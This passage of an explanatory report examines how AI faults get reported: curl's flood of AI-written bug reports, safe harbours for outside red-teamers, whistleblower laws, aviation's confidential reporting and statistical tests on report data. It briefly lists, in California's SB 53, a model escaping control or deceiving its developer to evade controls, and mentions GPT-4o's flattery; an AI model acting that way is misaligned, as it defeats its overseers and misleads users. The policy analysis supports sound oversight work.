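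The arithmetic above suggests that ending the bounty helped, but AI tools for finding bugs were also improving quickly at the time. A person who would have submitted an invented bug in 2025 might have found a real one with the same effort a year later. The two explanations are hard to separate without a comparison to a similar project that kept its bounty.

The change clearly did not reduce the number of reports. In May 2026 Willison quoted Stenberg's estimate that they were arriving at twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day. Most were detailed, long and credible. Once AI had made good reports easy to produce, curiosity, credit or concern for security seems to have been enough to keep people sending them.

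Good reports also take time to review. In one week in April, Stenberg counted seven reports, of which the team confirmed one. The other six may still have described real mistakes. *curl on OSS-Scanner* says that about 43% of vulnerability reports earlier in the year described "just a bug", a real mistake with no security risk. Someone still had to read each report carefully enough to tell whether it described a security risk.

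The maintainers have since limited the attention they give to reports. In July 2026, they accepted vulnerability reports only from customers with paid support contracts, so that they could rest. Since 26 October they have asked people to post less serious vulnerabilities in public, where others can help assess them. They still take reports, and in September a researcher at Anthropic, using an AI scanner, reported one of the worst curl vulnerabilities in a long time. The team confirmed it within hours and brought forward the next release.

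AI developers may face the same pressure from ordinary users. A chatbot can help the doctor turn a hurried remark into a clear report, but it can do the same for someone who has misunderstood the prescription. Staff will no longer be able to use fluent writing and technical detail as signs that a reporter knows what happened.

### Deposits, reputation and reproducible examples

A deposit raises the cost of a bad report without making a good one harder to write. If the 50-cent reporter had to risk $20, returned only for valid reports, the break-even chance would go back up to about 2%. An honest reporter with a 30% chance of winning $1,000 should still submit. But seven in ten such reporters would lose their $20, and some people don't have $20 to risk or a bank card that the company accepts. If there were no reward, as at curl, hardly anyone would put down a deposit just to help. The company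 would also profit from rejecting reports, because it would keep the deposits. Returning the deposit for any honest mistake would remove most of these problems, though staff would then have to judge who was honest.

A reputation system doesn't charge reporters anything up front. A platform can first read reports from people whose past reports were valid, or limit how many reports a new account may send. But most people who report to curl are doing so for the first time. The doctor may encounter only one serious AI fault in her career, so she will always be a newcomer. A report limit would hardly affect her, but if staff read experienced reporters' submissions first, she could wait months.

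A reproducible example is the best evidence that a software bug exists. Curl's maintainers ask for a script that triggers the fault, because they can run it and later turn it into a test. A chatbot can write a convincing description of a bug that doesn't exist, but a script that makes the real program fail is much harder for it to produce. An AI fault may not recur when somebody tests for it, and many affected people never see the input, so requiring a script would exclude patients and probably doctors as well as most of the junk reports.

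Companies can avoid much of this problem by accepting reports without proof and requiring proof only for a reward. The academic would need to supply the scripted consultations to claim one. The doctor could send her one faulty draft through the button in the tool without paying a deposit. She would not be eligible for the $1,000, but she would get a reply when the company had checked the draft. An unpaid channel would still receive mistaken reports, but nobody would have a financial reason to send 2,000 of them.

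## Protecting people who report

Someone who expects to lose her job for reporting a problem won't report it just because the form is easy and the reply is prompt. The engineer at the company that makes the note-taking tool may have signed a confidentiality agreement. The academic who tests the tool may be breaking its terms of service, and the patient may have to show strangers his medical record to explain what went wrong. The law now protects some employees. Researchers depend mostly on companies' promises. Patients in the EU have a right to complain, but little assurance that anyone will act.

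### Outside researchers

Suppose the academic opens an account with the toolmaker and runs 500 scripted consultations with invented patients. If the terms forbid automated use, the company could sue her or end the study by closing her account. In the United States, she might also fear prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

Longpre and Appel explain in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that companies' terms may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and that a broad reading can deter people from looking for flaws. The talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* adds that some researchers worry about their chances of getting a job at the companies they test. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), no major foundation model developer offered outside evaluators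 comprehensive protection at the time.

Longpre and Appel summarise a 2025 proposal by 34 authors for a safe harbour, a promise that someone who follows set conditions will not face legal action or other punishment. The company would publish rules for testing its systems and commit not to take legal action against a researcher unless it had evidence that she had broken them. The researcher would not have to prove her good faith first.

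In January 2026, HackerOne, the platform that hosted curl's bounty, turned a similar idea into a standard text called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor (HackerOne, 2026). The US Justice Department had announced in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the hacking law. But HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that this policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*). For example, someone who counts missing doses isn't testing security in the usual sense.

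Companies that adopt the text promise not to sue researchers, and to support them if someone else does. They can display a banner on their HackerOne profile, so researchers can check before they start. CyberScoop's report on the launch named no company that had adopted the text, and described OpenAI and Anthropic as controlling outside testing more tightly. OpenAI selects its own network of testers, some of whom may work as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's disclosure policy supports researchers' right to publish but asks to coordinate the timing. It also limits them to what is "minimally required" to show that a vulnerability exists. That limit suits a security hole, which one successful attack can prove, but showing that a tool drops the second dose in 70% of consultations takes many runs.

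A company's promise binds only that company. If the toolmaker rents its model, the academic's 500 consultations also pass through the systems of the model's owner, which has its own terms and has promised her nothing. HackerOne's text would oblige the toolmaker to support her in a dispute with the owner, but it couldn't prevent the dispute. GitHub's bounty programme addresses part of this problem. GitHub sends details of a researcher's findings to an affected third party only after that party commits not to take legal action, and it names the researcher only with her written permission.

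A company cannot bind a prosecutor or a privacy regulator either, but its permission helps because hacking laws generally concern access without authorisation. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* explains that a clear statement of permission may also help distinguish testing from a data breach under some privacy laws. The academic can reduce these risks by using invented patients. A company that promises not to sue her could still ban her account, so a useful safe harbour should cover account bans too.

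### Employees

An employee who reports a problem risks more than an outside researcher, since her employer can dismiss her, enforce a confidentiality agreement or give her a bad reference. Two laws now address these risks for AI. One is SB 53, California's law on the most powerful AI models (its employment provisions are on FindLaw). The other is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), which sets minimum standards that member states must write into their own law. It has covered reports about breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

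| | SB 53 | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers, contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff, plus colleagues and relatives who could suffer at work |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's transparency rules | Actual or likely breaches of EU law in listed areas |
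| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with power over them or the problem | The employer or a public authority; the public under certain conditions |
| What happens in court | If the report contributed to the punishment, the employer needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway | If the worker reported and then suffered, the court presumes retaliation and the employer must justify itself |

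The laws differ most in what they let people report. SB 53 covers dangers that break no law, but only catastrophic risks, which must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. An employee who wanted to warn the authorities about a user like the Tumbler Ridge killer, against her managers' wishes, would probably not be protected. The EU directive has no such threshold, but the report must concern a breach of the rules or of their purpose.

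Neither law clearly helps the engineer who knew about the dropped doses. Her employer is unlikely to be a "frontier developer", a term SB 53 reserves for companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. California's general whistleblower law would protect her if she reasonably believed that the company was breaking the law, but selling a tool that sometimes omits a tablet may be legal. The Institute notes that New York's law also covers substantial dangers to public health, even if only one person is at risk. In Europe, she could rely on the directive if, for example, the fault breached product safety rules.

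SB 53 also leaves unclear who counts as a "covered employee". The Institute suggests that courts could include anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team. Other employees still have protection when they report a breach of SB 53, such as a false public statement about catastrophic risk. Contractors generally don't, although AI companies often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue, though a lawsuit by the employee could cost the company much more.

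SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and share the reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly. A report that accuses an officer or director doesn't go to that person. Under the EU directive, a worker can go public and keep her protection if the authorities don't respond adequately by the deadline, usually three months, or immediately if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. SB 53 doesn't include journalists in its list of recipients for protected reports.

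The EU's AI Office, which supervises the largest models, runs a reporting channel for people who work with those models' providers. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, they can report anonymously and answer questions through a secure inbox without giving their names. In a scheme that is only confidential, the recipient knows who the reporter is and promises not to tell. Even anonymity offers limited protection if details in the report could identify the reporter, such as a description of a meeting that only four people attended.

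An engineer in San Francisco could report to the AI Office, but she would probably have to rely on that anonymity for protection. The EU directive works through European national laws, which may not help her against an American employer, and SB 53 doesn't list foreign regulators among its recipients.

The United States still has no equivalent federal law. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025, and it went to the committee on health, education, labor and pensions. Legisletter's tracker page *S. 1792*, updated in June 2026, showed no further progress. The bill would protect workers who take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. A worker who suffered retaliation could win back her job and double her lost pay. Senator Chuck Grassley, the bill's lead sponsor, argues in his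 office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements AI companies allegedly use deter people from going to the government. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

### Paying whistleblowers

Getting a job back after two years in court may not be enough for someone the rest of the industry no longer wants to hire. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, therefore also pays people who report. Under a 2010 law, a person whose original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of what the government collects. An employee who reported that an AI company had misled investors about its safety work might already qualify.

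Suppose an engineer earns $300,000 a year and thinks there is a one-in-three chance that reporting will cost her two years' pay. Her expected loss is $200,000. If her report has a 1 in 20 chance of leading to a $50 million penalty, an award of 10% of the penalty is worth $250,000 to her on average, which is $50,000 more than her expected loss.

A similar programme would do little under SB 53, whose penalties are capped at $1 million per violation. Even a 30% award would be at most $300,000, with an expected value of $15,000 at the same odds, and the SEC's threshold would rule out an award for a single violation. The EU's fines could support much larger awards. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* gives a maximum of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches of the AI Act. The directive lets member states give whistleblowers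 financial help during legal proceedings, but it does not create awards.

Critics worry that awards encourage employees to bypass their managers, or to delay reporting while the violation and the eventual fine grow. The SEC's rules address both problems. Someone who reports internally first has 120 days to go to the SEC and still be treated as having reported on the earlier date, and unreasonable delay can reduce an award. Large awards could also attract the kind of machine-written reports that overwhelmed the curl project.

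A more basic limitation is that awards depend on fines. Many of the AI dangers that worry employees break no law, so there would be no fine to share. Awards therefore make most sense for violations that carry large fines, such as lying to a regulator about test results. For other dangers, protection from dismissal is more useful.

### Users and affected people

The doctor faces some of the same risks as an employee who reports. If she reports the tool, she may embarrass the clinic that bought it and reveal that she signed notes without reading them. The EU directive can protect her if she reports a breach by the toolmaker, because it covers reports about organisations that people deal with through their work. It doesn't protect the patient, because he learned of the fault at home. He may worry that a complaint will damage his relationship with the only clinic nearby.

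His report could also reveal private information unrelated to the fault. The visit summary that shows the missing dose may also list his other illnesses, and a chatbot conversation can reveal far more. A reporting form should therefore let people remove passages and see who will read the rest before they send it. Investigators could lose context they need, but people might otherwise not report at all.

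Article 85 of the EU's AI Act gives anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act the right to complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale (activeMind.legal, *Article 85*, 2024 text). The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but the article doesn't entitle the person who complains to a decision, a remedy or a deadline.

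The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* accepts such complaints online, but only about systems that the AI Office alone supervises. These are mostly systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and AI built into very large platforms and search engines. A national authority would normally supervise a note-taking tool built on another company's model, so the patient would have to know who made the model to choose the right form.

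A patient complaining to the AI Office would also have to give his name and contact details. The Office treats complaints confidentially and asks for consent before referring one to a national authority. It gives the person a reference number and tells him if the complaint falls outside its remit. Under the EU directive, a whistleblower normally gets an acknowledgement within seven days and feedback within three months. There is no obvious reason why a patient should wait longer for an answer than a whistleblower.

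The right to complain is also less useful when the rules behind it do not yet apply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the EU has postponed the duties for many high-risk systems, including those that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. An applicant who suspects bias can complain today, but the supplier may not yet have to meet most of the requirements that would help to prove bias.

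Users can't use the AI Office's form to complain that a company has neglected its duties for general-purpose models, including the duty to report serious incidents. Businesses that build on those models have a separate channel. According to PPC Land, they must identify themselves, and the company they accuse can get access to the file. A business might therefore hesitate to accuse its model supplier.

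California offers a public route too, though a much narrower one. SB 53 tells the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for members of the public, as well as developers, to report a "critical safety incident". The person must give the date, describe what happened and explain why it qualifies. There are four kinds of incident:

- tampering with or theft of a model's weights that causes injury, death or damage to property
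- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls, outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Neither the missing dose nor Jim's months of conversation with Grok fit any of these. The public is also unlikely to know that someone has stolen a model's weights. The Institute adds that the Office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

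### How aviation protects people who admit mistakes

On 1 December 1974, the crew of a Trans World Airlines flight misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

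The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots' and controllers' organisations distrusted it, partly because the FAA could punish the people who reported. In 1976 NASA took over the reports and created the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA still pays for it. The process, which the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and a presentation by NASA (2021) describe, works roughly as follows:

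1. A pilot who has, say, flown at the wrong altitude sends NASA a report. A strip on the form carries her name and contact details.
2. Staff look for crimes and accidents. They forward those reports to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.
3. Two analysts read every report within three to five days. If they find an urgent hazard, NASA removes the identifying details and alerts the FAA or another organisation that can act.
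4. An analyst may contact the pilot to clarify what happened.
5. NASA stamps the strip with the time, returns it to the pilot and keeps no copy. Staff also delete anything in the report that could identify her or others.
6. Analysts combine reports of the same event and code them for a database that anyone can search.

The FAA can't use the pilot's report against her, and NASA won't reveal who sent it. According to the FAA, NASA had never breached that confidentiality as of 2021. If the FAA learns of her mistake another way, perhaps from a controller, it can still record a violation. But it won't fine her or suspend her licence if she shows that she reported the mistake to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when she should have known about it.

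This immunity applies only if the violation was inadvertent and didn't involve a crime, an accident or evidence that she isn't competent to fly. It also doesn't apply if the FAA found her in violation in the previous five years.

NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. NASA can't say how many accidents the alerts prevented. The FAA also warns that nobody investigates the reports or verifies their accuracy outside the alert process.

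### Does immunity shelter wrongdoers?

The US aviation incident reporting system originally gave immunity to everyone involved in an incident as long as somebody had reported it. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes how Langhorne Bond, the FAA administrator, tried to abolish this immunity in 1979. Bond said that the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, but that immunity had blocked another 116, about a quarter of the combined total. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have broken a rule.

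John Burton, who chaired the congressional subcommittee responsible, disputed how much of this was due to immunity. By his count, about 28% of the actions had stopped because the FAA had not checked with NASA within the allowed 45 days. In another 40%, he found problems with the FAA's equipment or procedures. The system's managers found that only about 3% of reports concerned an enforcement matter, so NASA got most of its information without the FAA losing a case.

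Abolishing immunity might have reduced reporting, judging by an earlier scheme. The FAA collected reports of near misses between aircraft from 1968 to 1971. After about a year it withdrew immunity, the number of reports fell dramatically, and it abandoned the scheme. But immunity alone was not enough. The 1975 programme also seems to have offered it, but attracted little support until NASA took over.

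The two sides compromised in 1979. Since then, immunity has protected only the person who reports, and the FAA has been able to complete its investigation and record the violation. The compromise also ended immunity for repeat offenders. Eisenbraun feared that people with an earlier violation would stop reporting, and some may have. But the system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, up from more than 5,000 a year before the change. More flights and online forms must explain part of that growth, but narrower immunity didn't destroy the system.

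Some people escape punishment for careless mistakes under these rules. In return, the FAA hears about mistakes it would otherwise never have discovered, and it can still punish deliberate violations. That seems a good trade when the mistake is honest and other people are likely to repeat it. It would be a bad trade if it protected a company that had knowingly sold a dangerous product or prevented a victim from suing for compensation, but the FAA's waiver does neither.

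### Would the same system work for AI?

Protection for people who report would probably work best for professionals who use AI. A doctor who signed a faulty AI-drafted note could lose her licence, as a pilot could for an error, and her mistake may be a sign that the tool's drafts are hard to check. A neutral body could take her report, remove her name and the patient's, and tell the toolmaker, for example, that version 3.2 omits second doses. Medical regulators could waive penalties for an honest oversight if she reported it within ten days. Each regulator would have to agree to this, because no single authority can promise immunity to everyone who works with AI.

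The engineer fears her employer more than a regulator, and the FAA's kind of waiver doesn't stop an employer from dismissing her. She could still benefit from a recipient that returns her name and keeps no copy, but she would need the protection of SB 53 or the EU directive if her managers guessed who she was. The patient needs somebody to protect his records and reply to him. He has broken no rule, so he doesn't need immunity.

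Anonymizing reports would be harder than in aviation. NASA can delete the airline's name and still publish a useful warning about a confusing runway sign, but a report about an AI fault is of little use without the product and its version. The neutral body would have to keep those details while removing any that identify people. If a fault appears only in long, intimate conversations, an analyst may have to summarize them because the originals would identify the user.

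Once the analyst returns the strip with the pilot's contact details, however, NASA can't reach the pilot again. This matters more when engineers need one more detail to reproduce an AI fault than when a pilot reports a wrong altitude. An anonymous inbox like the AI Office's would solve this problem better than a paper strip.

Another difficulty is that aviation schemes don't protect reports of accidents. A separate agency with expert staff investigates those, but most AI systems have no equivalent. If an AI scheme copied the exclusion, a doctor whose patient fell seriously ill would have less reason to come forward, and there might be no investigator to find the fault without her report. The scheme could instead keep her name confidential even after an accident, while leaving courts and regulators free to act on evidence from other sources.

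NASA runs a similar system for railways, and it lists healthcare, firefighting, construction and cybersecurity among the American fields with their own. These examples make an AI version plausible, although NASA doesn't say how well the systems work. A trial could start with doctors who use AI note-taking tools, since they have a clear reason to want immunity and enough training to recognise a wrong dose.

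## From single reports to evidence of a pattern

The doctor's one faulty draft can't show whether the tool often drops second doses or whether her microphone cut out for a few seconds. More reports help, but counting them can mislead. Suppose the toolmaker has 40 reports of missing doses from version 3.2, which doctors used for 80,000 consultations, and 10 from version 3.1, which they used for only 10,000. Version 3.2 has more reports but a lower rate, 0.5 per 1,000 consultations compared with 1 for version 3.1. Neither rate is the share of notes with an error, because many errors go unreported.

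Reports of harm also need to be compared with the usual rate of that harm. If 30 patients on hydrocortisone say they felt faint, an investigator needs to know how many would have felt faint in an ordinary week on the right dose. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Adverse Events Reporting System* says researchers need to know how many people had the vaccine and how common the health problem is anyway. A public file of reports doesn't include that background rate.

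Even the number of reports can rise without any new events. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) collects reports of health problems after vaccination in the United States. According to CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, the public VAERS files contained only the first report for each patient, vaccine and dose until May 2025. They now include later reports about the same events, so the files have grown.

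### Reports about one system, with a result that triggers action

Dai and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting as a way to organise such reports. People affected by a particular system describe what happened to them. An administrator combines their reports over time to learn how the system behaves, and certain results lead to action.

The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider such as a charity. A developer can match reports to the dates of its updates and undo a bad one, but it can also ignore an awkward result. An outsider can apply pressure through the press or the courts, though it knows little beyond what people send in and may run out of money.

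A group of clinics using the note-taking tool might agree to turn off the tool's medication section and send the drafts to the toolmaker if five doctors at three or more clinics report a missing dose within a month. These numbers are invented, and sensible ones would depend on how many consultations the clinics hold. The group should choose them before the first report arrives, when nobody has a reason to dismiss it.

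Dai and colleagues know of no scheme like this in mainstream use for AI, but two projects come close. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, gave people a browser extension for flagging YouTube recommendations they regretted watching. It found the problem was worst for people who didn't speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm. FairFare collects pay data from rideshare drivers, and its statistics have influenced legislation. Both projects were designed to measure something chosen in advance, so they were less likely to reveal unexpected problems than a general reporting scheme would be.

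Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025. A "report" in the database is usually a news article, so an incident with 58 reports may have affected only one person. Often a single prolific contributor finds all the articles about an incident. One such contributor told the researchers that the search ends when new articles stop adding anything interesting or time runs out.

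Nearly all the articles are in English, and they skew towards surprising or controversial events. The database has at least 41 incidents involving Tesla crashes, but readers can't compare Teslas' safety with that of other cars without knowing how far Teslas drove. Seven incidents concern police use of one gunshot detector, and Richards and colleagues warn that this may reflect the interests of a few editors.

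Editors have tried to fill in technical details missing from the articles by adding official responses from the companies involved, but 97% of the 163 reports tagged as responses did not meet the database's own definition. Richards and colleagues think the collection is more useful for studying how companies, victims and lawmakers react to a failure, but it would not help a clinic decide whether to keep using its note-taking tool.

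### Comparing a group's share of reports with its share of users

When all the reports concern the same system, an analyst can ask whether it harms some people more than others. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for this, in which the analyst compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the users. The group could be patients over 65, women under 30, or clinics that have installed version 3.2.

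Suppose a group makes up 20% of users and files 35% of reports. The ratio, which the test calls β (beta), is 35 ÷ 20 = 1.75. The group may suffer more harm than average, or it may just be readier to report. To separate the two, the analyst has to assume a limit, b, on how far the group's reports per harm could exceed the average. If the ratio is at least β, then:

relative risk ≥ β ÷ b

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. The table shows why the formula works, using an example system with 20,000 users, 200 reports, and one report for every five harms overall. The analyst wouldn't know the last figure, but it cancels out, so any other value would give the same relative risks.

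| | All users | The group, if b = 1.25 | The group, if b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 20,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Reports | 200 | 70 | 70 |
| Reports per harm | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Harms | 1,000 | 280 | 175 |
| Harms per 100 users | 5 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Relative risk | 1 | 1.4 | 0.875 |

If the group sends at most 1.25 times as many reports per harm as average, its risk is at least 1.4 times the average. If it might send up to twice as many, the lower bound falls to 0.875 times the average, so the group's risk could be below average, average or far above it.

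Investigators can't estimate b from the reports alone, but they can calculate that b would have to be 1.75 to produce this result if the group's risk were only average. If they find it implausible that the group sends 75% more reports per harm than average, they can conclude that its risk is above average. False reports also raise b, even if the group's members report real harm no more often than anyone else.

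The test also can't find a fault that affects everyone equally. With GPT-4o's flattery, for example, probably no group would have stood out. Even when harm is unequal, β has an upper limit for a large group. A group with 60% of users can't file more than 100% of reports, so its ratio can't exceed 1.67.

### Testing while reports are still arriving

With only 20 reports, a group that makes up 20% of users might easily file seven of them by chance. A statistical test can allow for this, but ordinary tests assume that the analyst looks once, after collecting all the data. A reporting scheme has to look repeatedly to find faults early. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm on one look has more than a 20% chance if the analyst repeats it 20 times as evenly sized batches of data arrive. If she keeps repeating it indefinitely, she will eventually get a false alarm.

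A *sequential test* sets a stricter standard that keeps the chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit, no matter how often the analyst checks the reports. Dai and colleagues tried several, and the easiest to picture works like a bet. Suppose a group makes up 20% of users, and she wants to know whether its ratio is above 1.2, meaning it files more than 24% of reports. She starts with an imaginary $1. Each report from the group multiplies her money by 1.38, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.88.

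If the group files 24% of reports, she breaks even on average (0.24 × 1.38 + 0.76 × 0.88 = 1). A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits her chance of ever reaching $20 to 1 in 20. But if the group files 35% of reports, her money tends to grow. After 60 reports, 21 of them from the group, she has about $6. After 120 reports, 42 of them from the group, she has about $35 and has raised the alarm.

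Watching many groups at once creates more chances of a false alarm, so each group needs a higher threshold. With 115 groups, the threshold would be $2,300 instead of $20. The number of reports needed grows much less, because the money compounds. The analyst in this example would need about 260 reports instead of about 100. The version of this method that Dai and colleagues use also adjusts the size of the bet as reports come in.

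They tried the tests on 2019 data about 183,000 mortgage applicants at three of the largest American lenders. They counted a refusal as harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio, and they defined the 115 groups by race, sex and age. Nobody had sent in reports, so the researchers simulated three patterns of reporting. The table gives the average number of reports before the betting test first raised an alarm, with the true relative risk of the group it identified in brackets.

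| Refused applicants who report | Testing for β = 1.2 | Testing for β = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly those with healthy finances | 638 (1.70) | 16,425 (1.98) |
| All of them | 519 (1.65) | 9,977 (1.89) |
| Mostly those with poor finances | 403 (1.65) | 4,629 (1.76) |

Small changes in β greatly affect how long the test takes, so Dai and colleagues suggest starting with a low value and raising it, which doesn't invalidate the test. At β = 1.4, with mostly financially weaker applicants reporting, a quicker but more approximate test needed 95 reports on average, compared with 718 for the betting test. But the groups the quicker test identified had a lower relative risk, 1.47 compared with 1.68.

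The β/b bound was very conservative here. In the first reporting pattern, one group sent 1.4 times as many reports per harm as average, so an alarm at β = 1.2 guaranteed only that the relative risk was at least 0.86. The groups identified had an average relative risk of 1.70. An analyst with real reports wouldn't know the true risk and couldn't assume it was so far above the bound. A high refusal rate also wouldn't prove discrimination, since lenders consider other factors such as credit history, but a regulator could use it to decide which applications to examine.

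### How VAERS helped to identify a vaccine risk

The second experiment used real reports from VAERS, which accepts them from anyone. US law also requires healthcare workers and vaccine manufacturers to report certain events. People who report an event don't have to show that the vaccine caused it, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) says investigators find most reported events unrelated to the vaccine.

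In early 2021, doctors began to describe patients who had developed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Dai and colleagues later ran their tests on the VAERS reports of myocarditis in the order they had arrived. For each of 29 groups defined by age and sex, they compared the group's share of reports with its share of vaccinations, using β = 2. They reasoned that if no group sends false reports at more than twice the average rate of all reports, a ratio above two must include some real cases.

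The betting test identified men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. *An Overview of Vaccines against SARS-CoV-2 in the COVID-19 Pandemic Era* reports that the CDC assessed the vaccines' benefits and risks, including myocarditis, on 23 June. The test might have pointed to young men three months earlier than that assessment, but the researchers already knew which of the many possible side effects to look for.

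This result is also hard to interpret as evidence about the vaccine because young men get myocarditis more often than most people anyway. They would probably have filed more than their share of reports even if the vaccine were harmless, so investigators had to compare the number of cases with the number they would normally expect.

*Myocarditis Cases Reported After mRNA-Based COVID-19 Vaccination in the US* (Oster, Shay and colleagues, 2022) did this for reports from December 2020 to August 2021, when Americans received 354 million doses. CDC doctors and other staff reviewed 1,991 reports of myocarditis. They accepted 1,626, rejected 208 and lacked the information to decide on 157. The researchers then used insurance claims from 2017 to 2019 to estimate how many cases would occur in any seven days without the vaccine. The table gives cases per million second doses of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine.

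| Group | Reported within seven days | Expected in seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Boys aged 12 to 15 | 70.7 | 0.5 |
| Boys aged 16 and 17 | 105.9 | 1.3 |
| Men aged 18 to 24 | 52.4 | 1.8 |
| Men aged 50 to 64 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Women aged 50 to 64 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

For boys of 16 and 17, the reported rate of myocarditis was 79 times the expected rate. Eagerness to report can't explain this, because the reviewers had checked the cases. Even if people reported every case in the country, the rate would exceed the background rate only if something was causing extra cases or doctors were diagnosing more of them. Doctors who had heard about the risk may have tested more patients with chest pain, but 96% of the patients under 30 whose hospitalization status was known had been hospitalized, so most cases weren't trivial.

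The difference between doses also fits a real effect. The reported rate for the same boys was 7.3 per million after the first dose, about a fifteenth of the rate after the second. It's hard to see why families would report so much more readily after the second dose.

The figures for older women show that low counts can be misleading. The reported rate of myocarditis was about half the expected rate, although the vaccine is unlikely to have prevented the condition. Some cases probably went unreported, and the reviewers excluded patients whose illness had another identifiable cause.

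VAERS can suggest a risk, but other data have to confirm it. *Meningococcal Vaccination* describes the usual next step, a search of the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which holds medical and vaccination records for about 10 million people a year. These records include people who never reported anything, so uneven reporting affects them much less. A study of patients at a large Israeli health organisation also found that young men had the highest risk of myocarditis.

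### What doctors wrote about an AI note-taking tool

The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) has an advantage over many AI reporting schemes because trained staff assign standard medical terms to every report. Complaints about AI tools are mostly free text, so someone has to work out which ones describe the same fault.

Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied such comments about a real tool like the clinic's. A large American hospital system had offered its doctors Abridge's software, which drafts notes from consultations. From June 2024 to October 2025, 470 doctors used it for 50,123 consultations and left written comments on 467 of them (0.93%).

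The researchers clustered the comments by meaning and removed 77 that didn't concern safety, such as one-word praise. They clustered the remaining 390 again. The largest group, with 72 comments (18.5%), was about errors in the names, doses and instructions for medicines. For example, the tool gave too little detail about how to reduce a dose gradually. The missing afternoon tablet would belong in this group.

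The tool's medication error rate could be higher or lower than the 1 in 700 consultations implied by these 72 comments. Some comments were about misspelled drug names, which may be harmless, and the count leaves out any errors that affected the 415 doctors who never left a comment.

A few doctors also had a large influence on the results. One wrote 151 of the 467 comments. The second-largest group, with 67 comments, was about sleep medicine and appears to reflect one specialist who commented often. Its size therefore isn't good evidence that the tool was especially bad at sleep medicine, though the errors the specialist described may well have been real.

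The researchers tried to correct for this by keeping no more than ten comments from each doctor. Of the 101 comments left, 21 were about medicines, almost the same share as before, so that result didn't depend on the most frequent commenters. The sleep group still had 13 comments, which must have come from at least two doctors. A scheme could avoid much of this difficulty by counting the different doctors who describe a fault as well as the comments.

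Automatic grouping also makes mistakes. On the first attempt, the software didn't place 148 comments in any meaningful group, although many of them clearly concerned safety. A person therefore has to read the ungrouped comments, since reports of a rare fault could easily be among them.

The hospital also surveyed doctors who used this tool or a competing one. Some praised the accuracy of the notes, while others described invented diagnoses, wrong immunisation records and notes that needed extensive editing. Dai and colleagues treat both sources as signs that safety problems exist, without estimating how common they are.

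### Estimating who reports less

If the 415 doctors who did not comment treat different patients from the 55 who did, faults that affect their patients may never be discovered. City governments have a similar problem with reports of fallen trees and flooded streets. If one district sends fewer complaints than another, it may have fewer problems, or its residents may be less likely to call.

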